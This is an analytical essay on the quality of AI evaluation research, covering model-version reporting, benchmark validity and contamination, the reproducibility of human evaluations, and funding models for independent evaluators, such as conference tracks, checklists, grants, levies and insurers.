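More precise wording would prevent much of the confusion. Iacono contrasts saying that GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024 with saying that language models score 68%. The dated claim stays true when a new model comes out. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist, VERSIO-AI, for researchers to report the exact model version, the test date and the main settings. Only 2.2% of abstracts on models with a reasoning mode report whether it was on, and only 21% of the full papers do.

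Even a model's name may not show which version a study tested. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), in *Authors’ Reply*, accept a critic's point that "GPT-4" can refer to several versions that behave differently, which makes it harder to combine studies in a review. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' data, only half of the randomised trials that named a model gave enough detail in the title or abstract to identify the version. If the full papers for the other half also omit the version, other researchers can't repeat those trials with the same model or work out how far it was from the frontier.

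## Are the tests themselves weaker, and which questions go unstudied?

Even a study of the newest model can mislead readers if its construct validity is poor, meaning that the test doesn't measure what the researchers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for testing things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. Researchers can't directly observe a model's "reasoning" or "safety" either.

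### How many benchmarks measure what they claim to?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. The selection began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

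One expert answered a list of questions about each paper, and a second expert repeated the work for 46 of them. Their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. That is only moderate, so the results are approximate:

| What the benchmark papers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured it | 53.4% |
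| Compared the results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or margins of error to compare models | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions covered contested concepts, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. A contested definition is still useful, because readers can see what the researchers meant and disagree with it. The lack of statistics is harder to excuse, because readers of most of these papers could not judge whether a gap between two models was due to chance.

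Statistics wouldn't solve every problem. GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, is meant to test how well language models reason, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the official one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that model A can solve 70% of new problems but has also memorised the answers to half of the published ones. It gets that half right, plus 70% of the rest, and scores 85%. Model B has memorised nothing, can solve 80% of new problems and scores 80%. The benchmark ranks A first, although B is better at maths. Adding more published problems would make the scores more precise, but A's score would still be inflated by memorised answers.

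Something similar seems to have happened with real models, whose scores dropped significantly when researchers gave them new problems like those in GSM8K, probably because the models had seen the published ones in training. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths. A high score is much weaker evidence of general logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading and arithmetic.

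Besides memorising answers, models can get undeserved scores by using clues in the wording of the questions. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, cites a study in which models scored very highly on benchmarks even after the researchers had removed the input that the questions were about.

### Can other researchers repeat human evaluations?

In language technology, researchers often ask people to judge the text that a system writes. They generally treat these human evaluations as the most reliable kind and use them to check automatic scoring methods, so an error can spread to later studies. In 2022, the team behind ReproHum, a UK-funded project, searched two leading publications for human evaluations that its partner labs could run again. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describe how few they found:

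| Stage of the search | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Mentioned human evaluation and participants, 2018–2022 | 177 |
| Suitable for repeating | 116 |
| Authors replied to emails | 45 |
| Authors could provide enough information to continue | 20 |
| Full details available for at least one experiment | 15 |

Most of the 61 unsuitable papers didn't contain a new human evaluation. The team also left out a few whose evaluations needed specialists such as doctors, followed people over time or would have cost more than $2,000 in payments to evaluators. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers included enough information for someone else to repeat their evaluations. Many didn't report how many people took part.

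In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023), the same team checked this estimate on 20 randomly chosen papers. Again, only 5% (one paper) had published the necessary material. With such a small sample, the true rate could be as high as about 25%, but the larger search suggests it is closer to 5%.

Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, report flaws in all six experiments the team chose for its first round. In one, people had marked the factual errors in a text, but the program that counted them kept only the last error in each sentence, so a sentence with three errors counted the same as a sentence with one. In other cases, researchers had dropped participants whose answers were too far from those expected, without recording a clear rule.

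Some of the flaws were minor, and six experiments are too few to estimate how common serious ones are. The researchers who ran these six had also been unusually willing to share their materials, and Thomson and colleagues see no reason to think that less open researchers make fewer mistakes. Corrections are also rare. In one of the two publications, they found only one correction between 2013 and 2022 of a flaw in how researchers had run an experiment.

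Later repeats had mixed results. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new attempts to repeat six experiments. In a test of questions and answers for children's stories, the second group of evaluators gave every system a lower readability score than the first group had, but ranked the systems in the same order. Someone could therefore use either group's scores to choose a system, but not to tell how readable the text was.

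In another experiment, two people checked definitions of scientific terms for errors. In the original, both people found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three systems. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large differences between the systems nearly disappeared. AI models that judged the same definitions ranked the systems in the same order as the original evaluators did, which suggests that the repeat may be less accurate than the original. Each version had only two evaluators, so one unusual person can change the result.

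Across 26 sets of results from 2023 to 2025, experiments with more evaluators tended to give more consistent scores. But one experiment with more than 130 evaluators gave very inconsistent scores when evaluators had to count contradicted facts, while another with only three gave consistent scores using a simple scale.

### How many people take part, and who is the comparison?

Small groups of judges seem to be common. In half of the 28 experiments that ReproHum examined in detail, five or fewer people judged the text. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read in full 284 more recent papers on systems that write long answers, summaries and similar text. They found that researchers hardly ever calculated in advance how many judgements they needed, and that only about half of the papers included the guidelines for judges. These figures may overstate how well researchers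 report their methods, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all, whether or not it was sufficient.

Human evaluation is also becoming less common in this kind of research. By Mei and colleagues' counts, 61% of papers on long text included it in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The number of papers with human evaluations almost doubled, from 446 in 2023 to 872 in 2025, but the total number of papers nearly tripled. More researchers now seem to use AI models as judges. This is reasonable when they have checked the AI's judgements against people's for the same kind of task, but Reiter says many don't check.

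For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 tasks in which people labelled data or judged text. The tasks came from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers often described how they had recruited people and how much material those people had judged, but they often left out training, pay and how far the judges agreed, especially in studies that evaluated models. Reporting improved over the period, and missing information doesn't prove that the work was poor. But when researchers don't describe training, readers can't tell whether the judges were well trained.

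Two-thirds of benchmark papers don't compare models with people. That comparison isn't always necessary, since a company choosing between two models can compare their scores directly. But if a model answers 70% of questions about contracts correctly, that score alone doesn't show whether it could replace a lawyer, because lawyers might score 60% or 95% on the same questions.

### Which effects do evaluators leave out?

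Developers and outsiders test different things. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Anka Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. They scored each on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a topic it didn't evaluate and 3 if it described a test in enough detail for readers to understand the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

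This comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers collected developers' reports whether or not they covered social effects, but found outsiders' studies largely by searching for those topics. If a quarter of developers tested for bias and described the test perfectly, while the rest didn't test for it, developers would average 0.75. A search for outside studies of bias would find only people who had tested for it, and they could average 3 without doing better work. The scores also measure how fully a report describes a test, not how good the test was.

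Only 15 of the 186 developer reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and outsiders published almost nothing about them. Developers also report less on environmental impact than they used to. The five models released in the second quarter of 2022 scored an average of 2.0 on this topic, while the 22 released in the same quarter of 2025 averaged 0.27. The mix of developers changed between those dates, but the researchers also found declines within individual companies. Reporting on bias fell too, although it rose again in the third quarter of 2025.

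Outsiders can fill some of these gaps more easily than others. Anyone can test a public model for bias by asking it suitable questions, but only the developer knows how much computing power it used in training or what it paid its labellers. Outsiders also study popular American models most, followed by Chinese ones, so less well-known models get little attention.

Safety research has similar gaps. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* covers more than 200 evaluations, few of which tested anything besides text, such as images or sound. Most tested the model alone, without its users or the setting in which they used it.

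There is even less research on what happens when people use these systems in ordinary life. Reiter says that language-technology researchers very rarely run randomised trials or measure real-world effects in other ways. ReproHum's detailed data are consistent with this. Of its 28 experiments, 26 asked people for their opinions of a text, and only two measured an effect beyond the text itself. However, ReproHum left out long-running and expensive studies, which are the most likely to measure such effects.

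Reiter gives an example of what researchers can miss. In a 2026 trial published in *Nature Medicine*, also led by Andrew Bean, AI models handled health questions well when they received a description of the case directly or when another AI model played the patient. They did much worse with real people, who often explained things confusingly. A benchmark of written cases would have made these models look more useful to patients than they were.

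### What ties these problems to money and careers?

None of this proves that poor funding or academic careers made the tests worse. Bean and colleagues didn't compare benchmarks by funder, and no study appears to have compared the quality of evaluations by rich and poor research groups. The table labels each possible link "shown" if people involved documented the cause in actual cases, "suggested" if some evidence fits it but also fits other explanations, and "assumed" if it is only plausible.

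| Problem | Possible cause | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers no longer have the files needed to repeat an experiment | Short academic posts | Shown in some cases |
| ReproHum repeated only parts of studies and left out expensive ones | Cost | Shown |
| Few people judge each system | Cost | Suggested |
| Few studies measure real-world effects | Cost | Suggested |
| Researchers skip statistical tests | Pressure to publish | Suggested |
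| Researchers skip statistical tests | Cost | Assumed, and unlikely |
| Researchers use vague definitions | Money or careers | Assumed |
| Developers leave out some social effects | Commercial incentives | Suggested |
| Outsiders can't measure labour or environmental cost reliably | Missing access | Shown |

Some authors replied to Belz and colleagues but couldn't supply their materials. The most common reason, and the clearest link to careers, was that they had left the position, usually a graduate studentship, and nobody had kept the files. Others worked for companies that wouldn't release the information, so academic careers weren't the only obstacle.

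The clearest evidence that cost limits research comes from work that checks other people's evaluations. The ReproHum team had limited resources, so it repeated single measurements instead of whole studies. Its grant ended in May 2024. In 2025, no lab outside the project submitted a repeat, and the organisers said that year's round would probably be the last. Cost also led Kunilovskaya and colleagues to check only 72 tasks by hand, which took about €6,300 of staff time. At that rate, checking all 2,667 would have cost about €233,000.

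Cost probably also explains some of the small groups of evaluators, but it can't be the whole explanation. A researcher who wanted 50 people but could afford only five would presumably have calculated that 50 were necessary, and could report that calculation in the paper. Mei and colleagues found that such calculations were extremely rare, although they cost almost nothing. Adding a margin of error to a benchmark score also costs little once the evaluator has the results. This suggests that many researchers either don't know they should do these things or know that reviewers won't ask for them.

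Reiter favours the second explanation, which fits his other complaints about reviewers and the pressure to publish. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies, links poor dataset documentation partly to the low status of dataset work. Both accounts are consistent with the evidence on academic rewards, but neither measures how much changing those rewards would improve tests.

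Poor training is a serious rival explanation. Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, attribute many mistakes to researchers doing by hand what software could do. *What Limits Us?* (2026) examines the limitations that language-technology researchers acknowledge in their own papers. About 6% mentioned weaknesses in measurement, and 1% mentioned missing information that others would need to repeat the work. Those shares look very low compared with the problems found in reviews of benchmarks and human evaluations. Researchers may not notice the problems, or they may prefer not to tell reviewers about them.

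The field's methods are also young, and its tests were weak long before today's huge conferences and expensive models. Reiter found that none of the 25 papers at a 1990 conference on generating text included a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. In the 1990s, Galliers and Sparck Jones called evaluation methods in language technology underdeveloped, according to a digest of their work in *CLARE*. They complained that researchers often weren't clear about what an evaluation covered, and Bean and colleagues found a similar problem decades later.

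There is some evidence of improvement. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 149 researchers in 2022 and 149 in 2024, and found that views and experience were moving towards better practice. We would expect this if the methods were maturing, though people may describe their own habits too favourably.

The closest available comparison of rich and poor groups uses the reports on social effects, and it covers developers rather than independent evaluators. Academic developers averaged 0.77 across the seven topics, companies and nonprofits each averaged 0.56, and governments averaged 0.36. These averages don't support one interviewee's guess that nonprofits test fewer things because they have less money. On environmental impact, the nonprofits Ai2 and EleutherAI scored 1.5 and 1.25, while OpenAI scored 0.29 and Anthropic 0. Google and Meta had two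 of the highest overall scores, so money may still help developers that want to report on these topics.

One developer employee interviewed for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. The researchers interviewed only ten people, but these comments are notable because they come from people describing their own industry. One interviewee from a nonprofit mentioned a lack of research staff.

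More money doesn't guarantee a valid test either. Humanity's Last Exam had a large prize fund and still contained many wrong answers. Medicine, which has far more experience with expensive trials, has serious problems too. Thomson and colleagues cite an analysis of trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. It found flaws in 44% of the trials for which individual patients' data were available, but in only 2% of the others. Flaws were much easier to find with the data, so the bad results from ReproHum's close inspection don't show that AI researchers are more careless than doctors.

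Medical researchers measure effects on real people more often than AI researchers do. Such studies are expensive, as METR's first trial of AI coding tools showed, and that probably discourages many AI researchers. But Reiter suggests another reason for the difference, that medical research has affected patients for decades, while language technology has only recently had many users. If he is right, these studies should become more common in AI even without a large increase in grants. High-quality trials of AI are already appearing in medical journals, run by people from a field where such trials are expected.

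## How could universities, journals and funders reward better evaluation?

Medical researchers run trials partly because their journals expect them to. AI conferences, universities and funders could create similar expectations, either by giving careful evaluators more credit or by paying for the staff and models they need. Conferences have adopted some of these ideas, but nobody appears to have measured whether they have improved AI evaluation. The best evidence comes from psychology and covers only one of these ideas.

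### Can conferences give more credit for testing and criticism?

Hiring committees count conference papers, so the most direct way to reward evaluation is to publish more of it. NeurIPS started a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 because researchers had too little incentive to work on them. For 2026, NeurIPS renamed it the Evaluations and Datasets track and widened its scope. The track explicitly welcomes audits of existing benchmarks, negative results and repeats of earlier evaluations, and authors don't need to introduce a new model or beat an old one. Accepted papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers, and NeurIPS aims to review them just as strictly, so hiring committees have no obvious reason to value them less.

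In 2026, NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track, which gives replications their own route to the conference. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* explains that replications do badly when reviewers look for novelty, because they offer no new design or record score. The challenge began in 2018 as an exercise in reproducing published results, and some university courses built their teaching around it. Authors must now first have their paper accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and a committee then chooses which papers to present at the conference. NeurIPS (2026) calls the track an experiment. The conference runs from December 6 to 13, 2026, so it is too early to know whether the track will help anyone's career.

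*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues for a further track for criticism. A replication can confirm a paper's numbers even when they don't support its conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher found that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned alternative. The researcher reported this on Twitter but never wrote a paper, believing that the field wouldn't value one. In another, a published critique received 2% as many citations as the famous paper it criticised, though most papers would also have far fewer citations than that one.

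A criticism track could attract nitpicking and personal attacks, and the critics can be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention one team that had to revise its refutation after finding errors in its own experiments. They would limit the track to criticism that affects a paper's main claims, and would let the original authors respond. They acknowledge that some critiques already succeed without a special track, including an award-winning paper that questioned years of apparent progress in reinforcement learning.

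Researchers could use any of these tracks to raise their paper counts with quick evaluations. Peer review doesn't reliably prevent this, since leading conferences had accepted all the weak benchmarks that Bean and colleagues found.

More tracks also need more reviewers. Zhong (2026) reports in *Want Better ML Reviews?* that about a quarter of the authors who answered a survey for the 2025 NeurIPS benchmark track thought review quality needed improvement. Zhong proposes giving reviewers points that they could use at several conferences. For example, an ordinary review might earn one point and an outstanding-reviewer award three more, while an extra expert opinion on a disputed paper would require 50, so an author would have to write up to 50 ordinary reviews to get one. Rewarding each review could also encourage people to write many quick ones, so the bonus for quality would probably need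 to be larger.

AI agents may make replication much cheaper. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face organised a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers accepted at ICML, another leading conference. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, an automated judge rated 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced and found at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants, plus $4,000 in prizes. Together, these come to less than $9 per paper, not counting participants' time and AI subscriptions.

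The event gave two points for fully reproducing a claim and two for fully disproving it, so participants had no reason to prefer either result. But it ranked participants by total points, which again rewards quantity. Independent teams also reached conflicting results on 242 papers. The method therefore looks most useful for deciding which papers people should carefully replicate.

### Would a smaller venue or better hiring help?

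In a reply to a reader, Reiter suggests a venue that publishes only 100 superb papers a year. Reviewers would examine each paper rigorously, and the venue would retract any paper whose authors failed to answer serious concerns raised after publication. If hiring committees valued one of these papers above several from ACL, researchers could spend longer on each study without hurting their careers.

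Nobody has tried this in language technology, and it would need a lot of skilled reviewing. As a hypothetical example, if reviewers spent two hours on each of 1,000 submissions and another 60 hours on each of the best 200, they would work 14,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, or $14,000 per published paper if 100 were published. A foundation could afford it, but a conference that relies on volunteers probably couldn't.

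Money also can't make a new venue prestigious. Schaeffer and colleagues say the online journal Distill was respected and peer-reviewed but never as visible as the large conferences. Because there are only 100 places, a doctoral student could spend three years on one excellent evaluation and still end up with nothing. Reiter thinks research culture is hard to change and mostly recommends small improvements to each experiment.

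Universities could change their hiring without waiting for a new venue. A committee could ask each candidate for three papers and read them closely. For ten candidates, this would take one person 90 hours at three hours per paper. The reader who described hiring panels to Reiter says that panel members usually work in other specialisms, so the university might also have to pay outside experts. One department can adopt this approach alone, but a student who doesn't know which departments read papers closely may still decide to write more papers.

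### Should journals accept studies before the results are known?

In a registered report, reviewers judge a study's plan before the researchers run it. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) explains that if reviewers accept the plan and the researchers follow it, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds. This is meant to reduce the pressure to produce positive results. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, registered reports would remove the advantage that careless laboratories get from false positives, but not the smaller advantage they get from working faster.

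*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% found support for their first hypothesis, compared with only 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is suspiciously high because, even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting an effect would support only about 80% of them. Either the ordinary papers had unusually powerful tests, or researchers and journals left out many negative results.

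The comparison can't show how much of the 52-point gap is due to registered reports. Researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, which would lower the share of positive results without any change in rigour. *Randomized Trial of Registered Reports* (Nosek et al., 2022) proposed a trial that could separate these explanations. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) still described the evidence that the format reduces bias as relatively limited.

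Registered reports would probably help human-subject studies and comparisons of new methods more than ordinary benchmarks, because researchers can usually publish benchmark scores anyway. They could also save money. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) argues that early feedback is especially valuable as computing costs rise. A reviewer who spots a flaw in the plan can point it out before researchers spend money on the experiment.

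Some AI venues have tried versions of this. *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems* lets authors submit plans in advance, according to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), and several machine-learning workshops have reviewed papers before the experiments were done. But *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) warns that registered reports are harder to run than simple preregistration because organisers have to find qualified reviewers for the plans.

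*On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (Massacci, 2026) proposes that software engineering conferences publish reviewed plans one year and results the next. Anyone could carry out a published plan, and the two papers would count equally. This would reward people who design good tests even if others run them. But the delay is a bigger problem for AI than for psychology, because a model named in the plan would be at least a year old when the results appeared. A better plan would give a rule for choosing the model, such as testing the highest-scoring public model on the day the experiment starts.

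Preregistration without review takes little time and costs almost nothing, but researchers may not follow the plan. Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered their audit of published studies and promised to stop if agreement between two people labelling each paper's main model fell below 0.80. They continued because an early calculation gave 0.896, but the correct figure was 0.681. They didn't repeat the check as planned, but they disclosed the mistake, and readers could see that they had departed from their plan because the limit was already public.

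### What would reporting rules cost a small team?

VERSIO-AI, the reporting checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor propose, has 13 items, which cover:

- **The model**: its exact version, how the team accessed it and when.
- **The comparison**: which tier of the model family the team chose and why, what kind of claim the paper makes, and what it compared the model with.
- **The settings**: whether reasoning was on and how much the model used, what tools and surrounding software it had, and how the team wrote the prompts.
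- **The result**: the sampling settings and number of runs, and whether the conclusions match the evidence.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject a paper without review if it leaves out any of three core items: the exact model version, a claim that fits the model's tier, and the reasoning setting if there is one. A paper that tested only GPT-5.4 mini, for example, couldn't present its results as evidence about frontier models. But under the checklist's separate specification, journals would reject papers for missing the version or the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor haven't yet reconciled the two rules, and journals would need a single rule to enforce.

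Reporting the core items takes about two sentences. A team that kept good notes might complete all 13 items in two hours, which would cost $100 at $50 an hour (both figures are guesses). It would cost more if the team had used a chatbot's website and couldn't tell which version had answered. Repeating 500 short questions through a programming interface at five cents each would cost $25, but repeating an agent test could cost thousands of dollars.

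The burden also grows when journals require several checklists. A medical team might have to complete both TRIPOD-LLM, which has 19 main items and 50 subitems, and VERSIO-AI. Behavioural scientists have their own checklist, *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to add their items to existing checklists where possible, which would reduce duplication.

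Enforcing disclosure of model settings would change many papers. Of the 3,052 full papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could assess, only 36 reported every setting that applied to their model. None of the 705 education papers did. Funders could also require disclosure as a condition of a grant, but this wouldn't affect studies without grants, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

Authors can also fill in a checklist mechanically, reporting every setting correctly but still drawing too broad a conclusion. The item on whether conclusions match the evidence addresses this most directly, but it isn't one of the three core items, and checking it takes judgement.

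Software can do some of the checking. NeurIPS already tells authors that reviewers will see a flag on any dataset submission with missing metadata (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) argue that manual checklists take too much effort to use at a large scale, and propose a format that lets software read how to run an evaluation. Software may also help editors spot broad conclusions. The AI model that Gringras and Salahshoor used identified about 75% of the abstracts that people had judged to be about AI in general, and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. An editor could use it to decide which papers to read more closely, but not to reject papers automatically.

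Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028. Better reporting by then wouldn't prove that the checklist worked, because AI researchers were already sharing more code and data before conferences introduced checklists.

### Who should pay for models and computers?

Requiring teams to report which model they tested can reveal that it was old but doesn't fund tests of a new one, so Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to pay for access to current models. They don't estimate how much this would change what researchers test. At $4 per attempt, which is close to recent prices for agent tests, comparing two models on 780 tasks would cost about $6,200. A funder could pay for 300 groups to run one such comparison each for less than $2 million.

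Grants for model access would probably help most with agent tests, where model use costs the most. Evaluators would still have to buy access from the developer, which can refuse to sell it, and researchers who use old models out of habit may ignore the grants.

Governments could also let evaluators use publicly owned computers. Researchers could use them to run models whose weights anyone can download and to examine how those models work internally, but they couldn't run closed models, whose weights the developers keep. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power, so the need is large in some places. A useful programme would guarantee computing time for several years and give the people who allocate it no say over the findings.

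### What could a three-year grant buy?

When students leave, their tests often stop working, and tracks and checklists don't solve this problem. A university could help by employing a permanent researcher and engineer to maintain tests, and judging these staff on whether the tests still work instead of on how many papers they publish. Most universities would probably need a funder's help to pay the salaries every year.

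Imagine that a funder has $1.5 million to spend over three years. It can pay for five separate one-year studies or for one team. The calculation below uses these invented but fairly modest assumptions:

- A researcher costs $120,000 a year, an engineer $150,000 and an assistant $60,000, including benefits.
- Each test has 250 tasks. Writing and checking a task takes four hours at $100 an hour, so a test costs $100,000.
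- Each model attempts every task three times at $4 per attempt, which costs $3,000 per model.

Each short study tests five models and employs a researcher for a year, an engineer for four months and an assistant for three months. The standing team employs all three throughout. It builds one test in the first year and another in the second, replaces a third of each test's tasks every year after that, and runs each test on 12 models a year.

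| | Five short studies | One standing team |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $925,000 | $990,000 |
| Writing new tests | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Replacing old tasks | $0 | $100,000 |
| Model use | $75,000 | $180,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,500,000** | **$1,470,000** |
| Subjects covered | 5 | 2 |
| Model results | 25 | 60 |

The short studies cover more subjects, which is better if the funder doesn't yet know which tests will be useful. The team produces more than twice as many results and can still test new models in the third year. This is more useful to a regulator or hospital making decisions about current models.

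The team's advantage depends on models being cheap to run. The highest average cost that Ndzomga reported for software bugs was $32 per attempt. At that price, testing each model would cost $24,000. After paying for staff and tests, the team could afford only eight results, while the same grant would pay for three short studies with 15 results between them. A funder should therefore find out what it costs to rerun a test before paying people to maintain it.

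Salaries matter just as much. At METR's minimum salary for 2026, the whole grant would pay for about five years of one person's work, with nothing left for tests. Raising the assistant's pay from $60,000 to $90,000 a year would cost the team another $90,000 over three years, the same as 30 of its model results. That could be worthwhile if it persuaded a skilled assistant to stay, but the same money would buy 900 hours of expert checking, or nearly two extra hours for each of the 500 original tasks. The errors in Humanity's Last Exam suggest that checking may be the better choice.

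A standing team may also keep a flawed method for too long, because it has invested in its own tests and changing them makes new results harder to compare with old ones. Five separate groups would be more likely to disagree. The funder could use the $30,000 left over in this example to pay an outside group to look for faults in the team's work.

Three years of funding is also temporary. The team costs about $490,000 a year, so supporting it indefinitely would take an endowment of about $12 million, paying out 4% a year. That is about a sixth of what donors committed to METR in six months. A few large foundations could afford to endow several such teams, but they would then have less money to move elsewhere if a team did poor work.

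### Who should maintain the benchmarks?

Someone could also fund the upkeep of a benchmark directly, whoever built it. Esposito and Zhang give a formal version of the public-good argument for using public money. In their model, a private producer chooses its spending to maximise

*α × social value − cost*

Here *α* is the share of the benchmark's value to society that the producer receives. The producer spends less than the ideal amount for society, and the size of the gap depends on how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish. If the benchmark's value rises with the square root of spending (an illustrative assumption that isn't in their paper), the producer spends *α²* of the ideal amount. A producer who received 30% of the value would spend only 9% of the ideal amount.

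Esposito and Zhang recommend that publicly supported benchmarks keep their current questions secret but publish how they choose and check them. Keeping questions secret conflicts with the rules of the NeurIPS evaluation track, which require authors to make their datasets public by the time they submit the final version. A researcher who wants a NeurIPS paper therefore has a reason to release questions that would be more useful if kept secret. One compromise is to publish some of the questions and give the rest to a public body for later tests.

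*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes three alternatives to the government doing the work itself: government contractors, outside groups with grants, and the AI companies. It suggests choosing partly by who has the necessary skills and information and who has a conflict of interest. For maintaining a public benchmark, that seems to favour contractors or grant-funded groups, since a company that kept the secret questions could use them to improve its own score.

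Whoever maintains an official benchmark has considerable power to decide which abilities count as progress. Funders could limit that power by supporting two groups with different tests, but each group would then have less money to check and replace its questions.

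## How could evaluators be paid without depending on the companies they test?

Foundations can support only a limited number of permanent teams, so most proposals for lasting funding rely on money from the companies that build AI. Kalkar and colleagues argue for charging these companies on economic grounds, because a company that runs a risky activity usually knows the most about the risks but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. It is difficult to collect a company's money without giving it influence over the findings.

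### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes?

Any arrangement has to settle who provides the money, who selects the evaluator, who sets the scope of the work and who decides what the public can read. Selection can distort results even when every evaluator is honest, though arguments about conflicts of interest tend to focus on the money.

Suppose five evaluators, using different methods, would report success rates of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% for a model on some dangerous tasks (the numbers are invented). If somebody picked an evaluator at random, the reported rate would average 20%. A company that knows their methods can hire the one that would report 10%, so the public sees half the average figure even if nobody lies and all five charge the same fee.

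The table compares six arrangements in their usual forms. Some can be combined, as when a mandatory levy feeds a pooled fund.

| Model | Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Who sets the scope | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays | The tested company | The tested company | The company and evaluator, by contract | The contract often gives the company a say |
| Pooled fund | Several companies, perhaps with donors | The fund | The fund and evaluator | The fund's rules |
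| Mandatory levy | Companies, under a law | A public body or separate administrator | The law and the evaluator's plan | The law |
| Insurer payment | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer | The insurer, according to what it covers | Usually the insurer |
| Taxes | The public | The government | The government | The government |
| Trust | One or more companies, in advance | The trustees | The trust's founding terms | The trust's founding terms |

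*Frontier AI Auditing* considers most of these options but doesn't recommend any of them yet, because there is little evidence about how well they work. It gives particular attention to insurers and regulators, who have more reason than a developer to want an accurate answer, since an insurer, for example, loses money if it underestimates a risk.

Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $100 million and puts the chance of a full claim at 1% a year. If an evaluation that costs $300,000 would lead to fixes that halve this chance, the insurer saves an expected $500,000 a year and should pay for it. But the insurer would pay only $100 million even if a disaster did $10 billion of damage, so it has no financial reason to care about damage above that limit. It also has little reason to test for harms that the policy excludes, or to publish what it learns.

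Insurance also depends on liability, because developers won't buy much cover for harm that no court would make them pay for. In their Tech Policy Press plan, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie therefore treat insurance as a long-term addition that needs stronger liability laws. They also warn that some AI risks are hard to insure because of their global scale.

Funding evaluators through taxes removes the company from most of these decisions. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the UK AI Security Institute has £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff, so a government can pay for serious testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry. That argument seems strong while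 the number of developers stays small. But a new government can cut the budget, public pay scales make it hard to match METR's salaries, and government bodies publish only some of their findings.

A trust protects the money once a company has paid it in. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions on user content, began with $130 million in an irrevocable trust, meant to last six years. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before anyone can end one. But Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta for further payments. A trust would have to be much larger to avoid relying on them. One that paid out 4% a year would need $250 million to provide $10 million annually.

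### How much would a pooled fund raise?

Koivula and Tlaie published their plan in July 2025. Each leading AI company would pay a small share of its capital spending, the money it invests in things like data centres and chips, into a common fund:

*annual contribution = 0.0005 × capital spending on general-purpose AI*

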